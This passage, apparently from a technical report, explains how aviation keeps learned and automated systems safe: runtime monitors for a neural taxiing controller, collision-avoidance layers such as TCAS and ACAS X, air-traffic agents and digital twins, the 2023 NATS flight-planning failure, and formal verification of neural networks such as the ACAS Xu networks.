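None of these protection systems supervised a neural network. Researchers studied that problem with a simple task, in which an aircraft taxis along the middle of a runway using camera images. A neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and an ordinary controller steers it back. Taxiing is the one part of a trip in which an aircraft can stop, so these experiments avoid the harder problem of controlling an aircraft that cannot. But stopping on a runway can still be dangerous, since another aircraft may be about to land there.

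Collins Aerospace worked on the task as a challenge problem set by Boeing, in a programme funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes four monitors around the network:

- **Satellite navigation:** adds up measured velocity to estimate the distance from the centreline. This is the preferred monitor.
- **Conventional computer vision:** finds the painted line with fixed rules. It takes over if satellite navigation fails or becomes less accurate, and it periodically corrects the satellite estimate.
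- **Inertial sensors:** add up measured acceleration. The system uses them only when the first two are unavailable.
- **Confidence:** checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, which helps to decide when normal taxiing can resume.

The order makes sense because errors grow at different rates. A velocity error of 0.05 metres per second puts the estimate off by 3 metres after a minute. An acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² puts it off by half a metre after ten seconds, but by 18 metres after a minute, which is enough that the aircraft could be on the grass.

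A contingency manager uses the best available estimate to order the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down is often enough. At a braking rate of 2 m/s², an aircraft taxiing at 10 m/s needs 25 metres to stop, compared with 6.25 metres at 5 m/s. Slowing down also gives the network more time to improve its estimate. The team generated the monitor selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

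To test the arrangement, they deliberately trained networks badly. They trained one only on morning images and had it taxi the aircraft at 4 pm, and trained another only on afternoon images and had it taxi at noon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe in both cases. The demonstrations show that the design can work, but not how often it does, because Cofer presents the results in pictures without counting runs, failures or needless stops.

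In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, Yuning He of NASA and Johann Schumann of the contractor KBR studied a similar system in a flight simulator. The network had been trained only on images from 9 am. A run counted as a failure if the aircraft strayed more than 40 feet (12 metres) from the centreline. The system did well in the morning and better around noon, but its success rate fell after 2 pm. By mid-afternoon the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway, which disrupted the network so badly that the system effectively stopped working.

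The monitor checks 28 rules. For example, the network's estimates must not freeze or jump about, and an aircraft that is already too far right must not keep pointing right for more than ten seconds. At 5 metres per second and 5 degrees off course, it would drift another 4.4 metres in that time.

One rule allows the system to operate only between 9 am and 2:30 pm. It would prevent the worst failures, but it still permits half an hour of operation after performance begins to fall. The time of day is also a poor indicator of shadows, since their position depends on the season and the direction of the runway, and there may be none on a cloudy day. A rule based on the sun's position, or on the image itself, would probably work better at other airports.

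The same monitor can switch between two networks. The first was better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the camera lens. The second was less accurate but less sensitive to dirt, so the monitor selects it when dirt appears in one of those places. If neither network meets the rules, a conventional fallback takes over. He and Schumann consider the chosen network safe to use because the monitor has checked the conditions. Their evidence comes from simulated runs, however, and is weaker than the proof one would want for a backup controller.

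### Several monitors at once

An aircraft in flight may have to avoid the ground, other aircraft and restricted airspace at the same time, without exceeding its structural limits. Shield AI, an American defence company, is building a safety layer with several monitors for Hivemind, its software for flying uncrewed aircraft. The company says the layer will comply with the ASTM F3269 standard. Its partner, Level 5 Autonomy Labs, is led by Mark Skoog, who spent decades developing collision-avoidance systems at NASA.

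*Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025), a post on the company's website, reports three sets of flights in 2025. In June, the ground-collision monitor flew on a Cessna 170 and issued "Pull Up" alerts for simulated terrain. In August, Hivemind steered a small remote-control aircraft towards simulated terrain, and the monitor intervened. In November, the company added a monitor that keeps the aircraft well clear of other traffic. With traffic on its right and terrain to avoid, a Bearhawk 5 light aircraft turned left and climbed.

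These are company claims, and the post doesn't give the number of runs per test, failures or needless interventions by the monitors. Shield AI planned to offer the layer to customers by mid-2026. The company was still developing the software to meet the standards, and the post names no regulator that has approved it, although it uses the phrase "certified safety assurance".

Adding monitors makes needless interventions more likely, even if each monitor works. If five monitors each intervene needlessly on 1% of flights, independently, about 4.9% of flights will have at least one needless intervention. A harder problem is that two monitors can require incompatible manoeuvres, such as a climb over a ridge and a descent below an approaching aircraft.

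Ranking the monitors determines which command the aircraft follows, but that command can avoid one collision and cause another. It is safer to look for a single manoeuvre that satisfies every monitor, as the Bearhawk's left-hand climb apparently did. There may be only a few seconds before the ridge and the other aircraft rule out every such manoeuvre, so the layer must act before then, even though each monitor on its own would have triggered later.

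## What protects air traffic from a wrong decision by an optimiser?

A controller or pilot has to act on the output of an air-traffic optimiser, such as a program that sequences arrivals at an airport, before it affects any aircraft. Other layers of protection may also catch a mistake before two aircraft collide. Because the aircraft keep flying, each layer has less time to act than the one before it.

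### Four layers, from hours to seconds

The distances below are for two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each. They close at 960 knots, or 16 nautical miles a minute.

| Layer | Who or what acts | Typical time ahead | Distance the pair closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow planning | Planners hold flights on the ground | Hours | None, as the flights haven't left |
| Tactical separation | Controllers instruct pilots | Up to about 15 minutes | 240 nautical miles |
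| Short-term conflict alert | A computer on the ground warns the controller | Up to about 2 minutes | 32 nautical miles |
| Collision avoidance | Equipment on board tells the pilots to climb or descend | 15 to 35 seconds | 4 to 9 nautical miles |

Flow planners delay departures when there are more flights than controllers can handle. If an optimiser gets this wrong, a sector (the block of airspace that one team controls) fills with more aircraft than the team can manage, but no two aircraft are on a collision course yet.

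Controllers then keep the aircraft apart. At cruising heights, each pair normally needs either 5 nautical miles of horizontal separation or 1,000 feet of vertical separation. Conflict-detection software must therefore combine two very different scales. Two aircraft at the same height and 2.5 nautical miles apart have half the required separation, and so do two aircraft with one 500 feet directly above the other. In a straight line, however, the second pair is only 0.08 nautical miles apart, about 30 times closer than the first. *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) describes a conflict tool that corrects for this by counting 1,000 feet of height as 5 nautical miles.

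The last two layers are safety nets, which are systems outside normal separation work that warn of an imminent collision or prevent it. A short-term conflict alert projects each aircraft's radar track forwards and warns the controller if two tracks come too close. Collision-avoidance equipment warns the pilots directly. Controllers must separate aircraft as if they didn't carry this equipment, so an optimiser shouldn't rely on it either.

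In a head-on encounter, the pilots may have to act before the aircraft breach the 5-mile separation minimum. The aircraft reach that distance only 19 seconds before they would meet, which is too late for a comfortable escape.

The two safety nets aren't fully independent, since both normally rely on each aircraft's transponder, a radio that reports its height. In 2006, a business jet flew over Brazil with its transponder not transmitting. Controllers stopped receiving its height, and the collision-avoidance equipment on the jet and on a Boeing 737 could give no warning. The two aircraft collided, and all 154 people on the Boeing died.

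### How ACAS X works out its advice beforehand

Most airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed. It first issues a traffic advisory, which alerts the pilots to look for the other aircraft, and then a resolution advisory, which tells them to climb or descend. If both aircraft carry TCAS, their units exchange messages so that one crew climbs while the other descends. A pilot who gets 35 seconds' warning and takes five seconds to start climbing at 1,500 feet a minute gains almost 750 feet by the closest approach, and the other aircraft's descent can double the gap.

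TCAS chooses its advice with rules that engineers wrote by hand. The designers of its successor, ACAS X, wrote a model of how aircraft are likely to move and a list of penalties, with a far larger penalty for a collision than for a needless warning. A computer then worked backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each situation, and stored the results in a table that the equipment looks up in flight.

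In a small example of the method, two aircraft are at the same height, and time passes in steps of five seconds. At each step, our aircraft can hold its height or move 125 feet up or down. The other aircraft holds its height with probability 1/2, and moves 125 feet up or down with probability 1/4 each. The penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 1 for each step of climbing or descending.

With five seconds left, holding height leads to a collision half the time, at an expected cost of 500. Climbing leads to one only if the other aircraft also climbs, so it costs 250 + 1 = 251. With ten seconds left, holding height gives an even chance of still being level (cost 251) or being 125 feet apart (cost 1, because one more step away removes the danger). The average is 126. Repeating this gives:

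| Time to closest approach | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of climbing | Entry in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 500 | 251 | Climb |
| 10 s | 126 | 64.3 | Climb |
| 15 s | 32.8 | 17.8 | Climb |
| 20 s | 9.6 | 6.3 | Climb |
| 25 s | 3.9 | 3.5 | Climb |
| 30 s | 2.6 | 2.9 | No advice |

At 30 seconds, waiting carries a lower penalty than giving advice, because the aircraft may well drift apart on their own. Climbing and descending carry the same penalty here, so the two units would have to coordinate which aircraft does which. Raising the penalty for each step of advice from 1 to 10 would delay the first advice from 25 seconds to 15. Choosing the penalties is therefore a safety decision, even though they look like settings.

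The real table also covers both aircraft's climb rates and the previous advice. Because sensors are imprecise, ACAS X averages the costs over the situations that the aircraft might be in. A fixed table gives the same answer to the same input every time, quickly, and engineers can inspect every entry. But the advice only minimises the expected cost under the model. It doesn't guarantee that two aircraft will never collide, particularly if a pilot behaves in a way that the model treats as very unlikely. (Researchers have also compressed the larger table for uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu, into neural networks, which are harder to check.)

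### Why the pilots must ignore the controller

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner were both flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had working TCAS. The Boeing's side of this timeline comes from the German accident investigators, in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), and the Tupolev's from the aviation journalist David Learmount:

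| Seconds before impact | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | |
| 43 | | Controller orders a descent, and the crew soon begins one |
| 36 | TCAS advises a descent | TCAS advises a climb, but the crew keeps descending |
| 34 | Crew begins to descend | |
| 29 | | Controller repeats the order to descend |
| 22 | TCAS advises a faster descent | |
| 13 | Crew reports its descent to the controller | |
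| 8 | | TCAS advises a faster climb |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died. The Boeing took 12 seconds to reach a descent rate of 1,500 feet a minute. If it had then held that rate and the Tupolev had stayed level, they would have passed about 700 feet apart, so the controller's order was worse than giving no order.

The controller could not see what TCAS had advised. The two TCAS units had coordinated manoeuvres in opposite directions, and an order from the ground to one crew disrupted that coordination. FlightGlobal quotes the BFU as saying that the design of TCAS allows only one procedure after a resolution advisory, which is to follow it. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, says the advice takes precedence over everything except fundamentals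 such as avoiding the ground.

The BFU found the 2002 rules incomplete and partly contradictory, and counted this among the causes. Under international rules, pilots must now follow the advisory even if a controller says otherwise. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop giving that aircraft instructions until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. Any software that suggests clearances would need to follow the same rule and receive the pilot's reports.

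Other layers had already failed that night. One controller was working alone while a colleague rested, a practice the Swiss air navigation company had tolerated for years. Maintenance had removed the visual conflict alert from the controller's screen and cut the main telephone line. Controllers in Karlsruhe got an alert about two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through to Zurich.

Clearer rules haven't removed the problem entirely. In June 2011, pilots of a business jet in Swiss airspace obeyed an instruction to descend despite a conflicting collision-avoidance warning. FlightGlobal reports that they faced a "high risk of collision" with an Airbus A319.

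### What learned software does in air traffic today

Learned software in air traffic management mostly makes forecasts. Eurocontrol's centre in Maastricht has used machine learning to predict the routes aircraft will fly, which often differ from their filed plans. This helps planners judge how busy each sector will be. In the United States, NASA has worked with airlines around Dallas on a tool that uses learned predictions of delays to suggest less congested departure routes. Airline and air traffic control staff decide whether to use the suggested routes.

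Tools that optimise traffic don't have to use machine learning. American controllers already use calculated schedules to space out arrivals (Aziz and Wei, 2026, *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*).

Learned systems do not appear to issue clearances, the instructions that pilots must follow, though exceptions are hard to rule out. Recent research treats even a supervised trial as a future step. A British case study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, describes a hypothetical trial in which a learned agent recommends clearances and a controller accepts, changes or rejects them before speaking to the pilot. The study says the UK has no established route for approving such an agent.

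The European research project AWARE is exploring an assistant with an advisory mode, in which the controller does everything, and an execution mode, in which the software carries out its own proposal. The assistant uses machine learning, but the tool within it that detects conflicts and proposes solutions is deterministic and not learned. The tool checks each solution with the aircraft responding immediately, after 15 seconds and after 30 seconds, and labels it conflict-free only if no conflict occurs in any of the three cases.

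Pérez-Castán and colleagues describe the execution mode in two ways. In the first, the assistant acts by itself after informing the controller for a set period, initially 30 seconds. In the second, the controller must accept the proposal before the assistant acts. Under the first description, a controller who is busy with another conflict could approve a manoeuvre by doing nothing.

### Learning to keep aircraft apart

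Aziz and Wei trained a neural network to keep air taxis apart, using multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many simulated aircraft learn together by trial and error. Each second, the network outputs a command for an aircraft to speed up by 5 knots, slow down by 5 knots or hold its speed. Training rewards the network for keeping the aircraft near its preferred speed and penalises it for conflicts, including a penalty of 100 when the aircraft comes within 500 feet of another.

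The network trained on about 75 days of simulated traffic on two routes with varying crossing angles. Aziz and Wei then tested three trained copies on layouts that the network had not seen, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. They compared it with an earlier design:

| Layout | Near-collisions per run: new network | Near-collisions per run: earlier design | Time too close: new network | Time too close: earlier design |
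|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three routes merging | 0.001 | 0.005 | 30 s | 225 s |
| Merge followed by a crossroads | 0 | 0.010 | 97 s | 556 s |
| Random routes | 0.003 | 0.012 | 1,569 s | 1,486 s |

"Time too close" is the total time per run that pairs of aircraft spent within 5 nautical miles of each other. The new network did much better on the first two layouts. On random routes it had fewer near-collisions, but pairs spent 26 minutes per run too close together, slightly more than with the earlier design. Five nautical miles is a wide margin for air taxis that fly at 60 to 120 knots, so the result is less alarming than it would be for airliners. Changing only speed also rules out many escape manoeuvres.

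The simulation also made the task easier by giving every aircraft perfect information about the others. On the random routes, it allowed a run to end early for an aircraft that was too close to another but could slow to a stop. A hovering air taxi can do that while its battery lasts, but an airliner can't, so these results are weak evidence about airliners. Aziz and Wei expect TCAS or ACAS X to handle the conflicts that speed changes cannot resolve, but nothing in their design checks the network's advice before then.

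### Simulating a plan before acting on it

Agent Mallard is a rules-based program for airliners in cruise, climb and descent. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, designed it to test every plan in a simulation before sending an instruction. It repeats this cycle every few seconds:

1. It gives each aircraft an efficient plan that ignores the other traffic.
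2. It simulates the next hour several times, with different winds and delays in the pilots' responses.
3. It also simulates 15 minutes in which no aircraft receives any further instruction.
4. If two aircraft come too close, it changes their plans using a ranked list of standard solutions, such as moving both to parallel lanes or sending one lower.
5. It simulates the whole sector again, because the change may have caused a new conflict.

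Mallard tries up to three changes in a row before it backtracks. If each conflict has five possible solutions, it may have to test 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 plans. This is manageable because aircraft follow fixed lanes, so Mallard doesn't have to consider every heading.

The lanes lie 3.5 nautical miles either side of a route's centreline. If each aircraft stays within 1 nautical mile of its lane, two aircraft in opposite lanes are at least 7 − 1 − 1 = 5 nautical miles apart. Kent and colleagues call this a guarantee, but the navigation standard they rely on requires that accuracy for only 95% of flight time.

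The 15-minute test is the most useful idea in the design. It resembles a Simplex monitor's check that the backup could recover, except that the backup here is to give no further instructions. Aircraft can't stop in flight, so the closest air traffic comes to a safe state is one in which nobody has to give an instruction for a while.

When Mallard finds no safe plan, it sends both aircraft to empty levels and alerts a controller. Kent and colleagues count this as a failure of the agent, and they don't describe a simulation of the fallback. An aircraft on its way to an empty level may have to pass through an occupied one, so the fallback is not yet a verified backup controller.

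British controllers who went through example scenarios found Mallard's reasoning broadly familiar. Mallard also resolved conflicts in a few simple simulations, but Kent and colleagues give no success rates or computing times. The learned network's performance has therefore been measured better, though Mallard is better designed to catch its own mistakes. The results can't show which controls traffic more safely, because the aircraft, rules and tests were different.

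### When the simulator is wrong

Mallard runs its simulations in BluebirdDT, a digital twin (a detailed virtual copy) of the high-altitude airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages. BluebirdDT comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider. Researchers also use BluebirdDT to test agents, so a single error in it could make both Mallard and its tests fail, which is known as a common-cause failure. If the twin predicts that an aircraft will descend faster than it really does, Mallard may approve a dangerous plan and still pass the test.

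The twin draws on records of over 20 million flights. To predict how an aircraft will climb or descend, it combines the physics of flight with learned corrections and random variation. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, set out the evidence that people would need before trusting its results. They divide the argument into four parts:

- **Data:** the radar, weather and clearance records must be complete, correct and relevant.
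- **Virtual airspace:** replaying a recorded flight must reproduce what happened.
- **Predictions:** simulated flights must match real flights that the developers kept out of the training data.
- **Agents:** messages must reach the agents correctly and on time, and assessors must be able to judge the agents' plans.

Each part depends on the one before it. For instance, some records contain "descend now" when the controller told the pilot to descend when ready. Unless someone corrects the error, the twin will start the descent too early, even if its physics are good.

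The twin's predictions also need checking separately for each aircraft type and manoeuvre, because average accuracy isn't enough. Their uncertainty must be right too. If the twin gives a range that should contain 95% of real flights, about 95% of them must fall inside it.

For descending Boeing 737-800s, Keane and colleagues report a difference of 31.8 seconds between the simulated and real distributions of the time to reach the bottom of the descent. This is roughly how far the simulated times would have to shift, on average, to match the real ones. An aircraft flying at 400 knots covers 3.5 nautical miles in that time, most of the required separation of 5. A conflict that is absent from the simulation may therefore still happen, although the twin doesn't necessarily misplace each aircraft by that much. Keane and colleagues set no pass mark for this measure.

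The twin also cannot yet represent holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait, or instructions that take effect later. It treats an instruction to fly at "at least 220 knots" as exactly 220. Keane and colleagues don't claim the twin is ready for its intended use. They also question whether anyone can approve a twin separately from the agents that train in it, since the combination may behave in ways that neither does alone. A trial that compared an agent's proposals with live traffic, without sending them to pilots, would help reveal such problems.

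### A kill switch that takes hours

Switching off an air traffic optimiser is easy, but the aircraft it was organising are still in the air. Controllers must go back to manual work, and planners must reduce traffic to a level the controllers can handle. The UK had to do this on 28 August 2023, after a failure in flight-planning software that used neither machine learning nor optimisation.

The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), traces the failure to a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Eurocontrol had added waypoints to the plan, as it normally does. The NATS software then looked for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace, and rejected two candidates because they weren't in the airline's original plan. The next candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code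 DVL. The original plan did contain that code, but it referred to Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

The software therefore calculated that the flight would leave UK airspace long before entering it. It stopped, as its designers intended, to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and stopped too. Both systems failed within about 20 seconds. This was a common-cause failure, and the backup was certain to fail because it ran the same deterministic software on the same input. The two systems had separate power supplies and rooms, which would have helped after a fire or a hardware fault but made no difference here.

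NATS had told the manufacturer that the software must handle duplicate waypoint codes, but the programmers left out the necessary logic. The software had since processed over 15 million plans, none of which contained this combination. By the rule of three, that record gives 95% confidence only that fewer than one plan in 5 million would cause a failure. At 7,000 plans a day, that limit still allows a failure about every two years.

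Restarting didn't help, because the queue resent the same plan each time. NATS called the manufacturer more than four hours after the failure, and the manufacturer estimates that it found the solution within half an hour.

Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with a typical 800 in a busy hour. The controllers' system held four hours of flight data, but NATS says staff can keep it up to date by hand for only about two hours. Eurocontrol limited UK traffic to 360 flights an hour at 11:00, 60 at 12:20 and 30 at 13:00. NATS began to relax the limits at 15:24 and lifted them at 18:03. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result, so in that sense the kill switch worked.

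It was a success, but the panel estimated that it cost £75 million to £100 million in total, including about £65 million in losses to airlines. The CAA's *Aviation regulator publishes Independent Review* says that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, including 300,000 whose flights were cancelled.

NATS calculated that replacing 80% of the automatic capacity with manual entry would take about 200 extra staff and cost £10.75 million a year. On cost alone, this might pay for itself if it prevented a failure of this size every seven to nine years. But NATS argued that so much manual entry would introduce dangerous errors, and the panel accepted that the extra staff weren't justified. Backup software that differs from the main software seems a better remedy for this kind of failure, though the panel only asked NATS to review its policy on this. NATS already uses different software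 for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar.

An optimiser that raises capacity would be harder to switch off. Suppose a sector takes 20 minutes to cross, and software lets it handle 60 aircraft an hour, so it contains about 20 at a time. Controllers working alone can manage only 40 an hour, or about 13 at a time. If the software fails, they have about seven aircraft too many. Holding flights on the ground doesn't help with those already in the air, so if most arrivals took off an hour before reaching the sector, the overload could last more than an hour. Planners should therefore limit traffic to what controllers can handle without the software, or have a tested way to move the extra aircraft elsewhere.

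### Can a controller take over in time?

The British staff had hours to adapt, but a controller responding to a short-term conflict alert has about two minutes. Suppose the controller takes 10 seconds to notice the alert and another 10 to give an instruction and hear the pilot repeat it. The pilot then takes 10 seconds to begin climbing, and gaining 1,000 feet at 1,500 feet a minute takes 40 more. That leaves 50 seconds to understand the situation and choose an instruction that won't cause another conflict.

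A controller who has spent an hour watching software direct traffic may first have to work out where every aircraft is going, while one who has been directing the aircraft may need only a few seconds to respond. The *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* case study cites decades of research showing that passive monitoring weakens situational awareness. It warns that this can happen even if the software only advises and the controller keeps full authority. Explaining each recommendation might keep the controller engaged, but reading explanations also takes attention away from the traffic.

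The case study gives no measured takeover times, so it can't show whether 50 seconds would be enough. Researchers could measure takeover times by having controllers supervise an agent in a simulator for an hour or more, then giving them a bad recommendation without warning. The test should include long quiet periods, since a controller who expects a failure every few minutes will stay unusually alert.

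A short-term conflict alert avoids much of this problem because the human controls the traffic while the software monitors it. An optimiser could likewise check clearances that the controller has chosen, though it would then save less work. If the software controls the traffic instead, controllers should regularly work without it to keep their skills. Even a well-practised controller can't be relied on to prevent a collision that is 35 seconds away, so equipment on the aircraft does that job.

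## Can a neural network be proved to stay within limits?

Some neural networks can be verified, although the safety layers described so far are designed as if none could be. A trained network is a long formula, and a computer can sometimes prove that the formula obeys a rule for every input in a range, including inputs that nobody has tested.

For an aircraft, the rule might be that the network never advises flying straight on when another aircraft is close and directly ahead. A program called a verifier tries to prove the rule, and it either succeeds, finds an input that breaks the rule, or runs out of time.

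### A network small enough to check by hand

Researchers mostly verify networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. This network has two of them:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 1, and the rule is that y must never be negative.

The quickest method is bound propagation, which calculates a range for each part and combines the ranges. As x goes from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 goes from −1 to 1, so the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. The second outputs a value between 0 and 0.5. The lowest possible value of y therefore seems to be 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the highest 1 − 0 = 1.

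These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the rule. A value of −0.5 would require the first ReLU to give 0, which happens only when x is 0.5 or less, and the second to give 0.5, which happens only when x is 1. Bound propagation doesn't account for both ReLUs receiving the same x.

Case splitting solves this. Both ReLUs switch on at x = 0.5, so the verifier treats the two halves separately:

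- If x is at most 0.5, both ReLUs give zero, so y = 0.
- If x is at least 0.5, both pass on their inputs, so y = (2x − 1) − (x − 0.5) = x − 0.5, which lies between 0 and 0.5.

So y is never negative, and its true range is 0 to 0.5.

Modern verifiers put off splitting by using sloping bounds instead of fixed ones. In this example, the first ReLU is at least 0.25 × (2x − 1), and the second is at most 0.5x. Subtracting gives y ≥ −0.25, which is better than −0.5 but still not enough. Sloping bounds are enough to prove that y never exceeds 0.5, because the first ReLU is at most x and the second is at least x − 0.5.

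Splitting gets slow because each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 ReLUs that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than any computer could check one by one. In practice, the verifier can rule out many cases. If x ran only from 0.6 to 1, for example, both ReLUs would always be on and the verifier wouldn't need to split. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

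Proofs can take much longer when they cover a wider range of inputs. In one test, proving that a network's advice stayed the same around a particular input took 6 seconds. Letting the inputs vary ten times as far increased the time to about four hours.

### Forty-five networks for avoiding a collision

Katz and colleagues ran those tests on networks for ACAS Xu, the uncrewed-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. ACAS Xu can report that the aircraft is clear of conflict or advise a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its advice table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes as too large for older aircraft computers.

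Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. They started with a single network, then replaced it with 45 smaller ones to get answers faster. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. It has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes, under 1/600 of the table's size.

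The networks are harder to check than the table because they also give answers for inputs between its entries. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues pointed out that this could not rule out a bad answer on an untested input.

The verifier Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems that is unrelated to the Simplex architecture. It temporarily lets a ReLU's output differ from the value its input requires, then corrects the mismatch. It splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only after correcting that ReLU five times. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

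They checked ten rules, including these:

| Rule | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the penalty score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks; 4 ran out of time | 110 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, never advise "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested on each version | 11 hours |
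| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn | Proved for the one network tested | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, never advise a strong turn | Ran out of time | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", advise only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Broken | 11 hours |

Checking the ten rules took about ten days of computing in total, not counting the attempts that ran out of time. For the broken rule in the last row, the check found an input for which the network's output differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown signs of this problem, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

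Another rule failed on 35 networks, but the rule was at fault. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is distant, and the researchers later accepted this behaviour.

Verifiers have since become much faster. An annual competition sets the same ten rules as 186 separate problems, each with a limit of 116 seconds, so the full set takes at most six hours. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three of the 13 entrants settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. One of the three, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45 problems. Some of the gain comes from better hardware,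 since all three ran on machines with graphics processors.

### Why correct advice can still lead to a collision

A neural network can be proved to follow a safety rule and still allow a collision. Suppose the rule is that it never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. The network could satisfy this rule by advising a strong left turn one second and a strong right turn the next. A strong turn changes the aircraft's heading by 3 degrees a second, so the aircraft would fly almost straight. At 200 metres per second, it would move only about 105 metres sideways in 20 seconds, compared with 1.9 kilometres if it kept turning left.

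To rule this out, a verifier must analyse the network together with the motion of both aircraft:

1. It starts with a range of positions and speeds.
2. It finds every piece of advice that the network could give anywhere in that range.
3. It calculates where each piece of advice could take the aircraft by the next decision.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new ranges until the encounter is over.

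If none of the ranges includes a collision, the encounter is safe from every starting point in the first range. But the number of ranges to check can grow quickly. If the network could produce either of two outputs at each step, there would be over a million possible sequences of outputs after 20 steps. The verifier can merge similar ranges to keep the number down, but the merged ranges are wider and may include collisions that could never happen.

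*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports that this kind of analysis verified the safety of VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, two open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X. Both are simplified stand-ins, so the proofs don't extend to the ACAS Xu networks.

The result for an early ACAS Xu prototype was much worse. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from collisions and found that the system could allow one, even with perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advice instantly and an intruder that only flies straight. Their analysis covers an approximation that rounds the aircraft's state to fixed steps, but the result is still a serious warning, because the same family of networks had passed many of the checks on single pieces of advice.

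Researchers have used similar methods to verify a car's learned emergency-braking controller together with a model of the car (study cited in Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*).

### Keeping the table where the proof fails

Engineers can combine the networks with part of the table in a hybrid design. They divide the possible inputs into small regions and try to prove, for each one, that the network gives the same advice as the table. They delete the parts of the table where the proof succeeds and keep the parts where it fails or runs out of time. In flight, the computer finds the region that contains the current input and uses the table if that part was kept, or the network if it was deleted.

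The advice then always matches the original table's, so the evidence engineers have gathered for the table still applies, including evidence about whole encounters, which proofs about single outputs could not provide. The hybrid also keeps any mistakes in the table.

The storage saved depends on how much of the table the proofs cover. If they covered 90% of a 2-gigabyte table, about 200 megabytes would remain, a tenfold reduction instead of more than 600-fold. Failures are likely to cluster where the best advice changes, say from a weak left turn to a strong one, because the network may put the boundary in a slightly different place.

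*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes proofs of roughly the kind this design needs. They showed that an ACAS Xu network could not give wrong advice in 125 regions of its inputs. In another 52, they excluded only particular wrong answers, so a hybrid would still have to consult the table there. Regions can differ greatly in size, so these counts are a poor guide to how much of the table engineers could delete.

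### How large a network can be

The 2026 competition included networks of very different sizes. In the table below, parameters are the numbers that training sets, and the results are those of the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN:

| Network | Parameters | Rules proved | Rules broken | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small image classifiers (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
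| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Whether a proof succeeds depends on the type of network and the rule being proved, not only on the network's size. The proofs for the largest network concern small changes to individual photographs, in some cases to a single pixel. No verifier proved any rule for the traffic-sign networks.

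Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it may become less accurate. One network trained this way correctly classified about 85% of a set of small photographs in ten categories. For only about 60% of the photographs could a verifier prove that the answer was right and would not change if the image were altered slightly. For another network, trained to withstand alterations four times as large, the figures fell to 57% and 35%.

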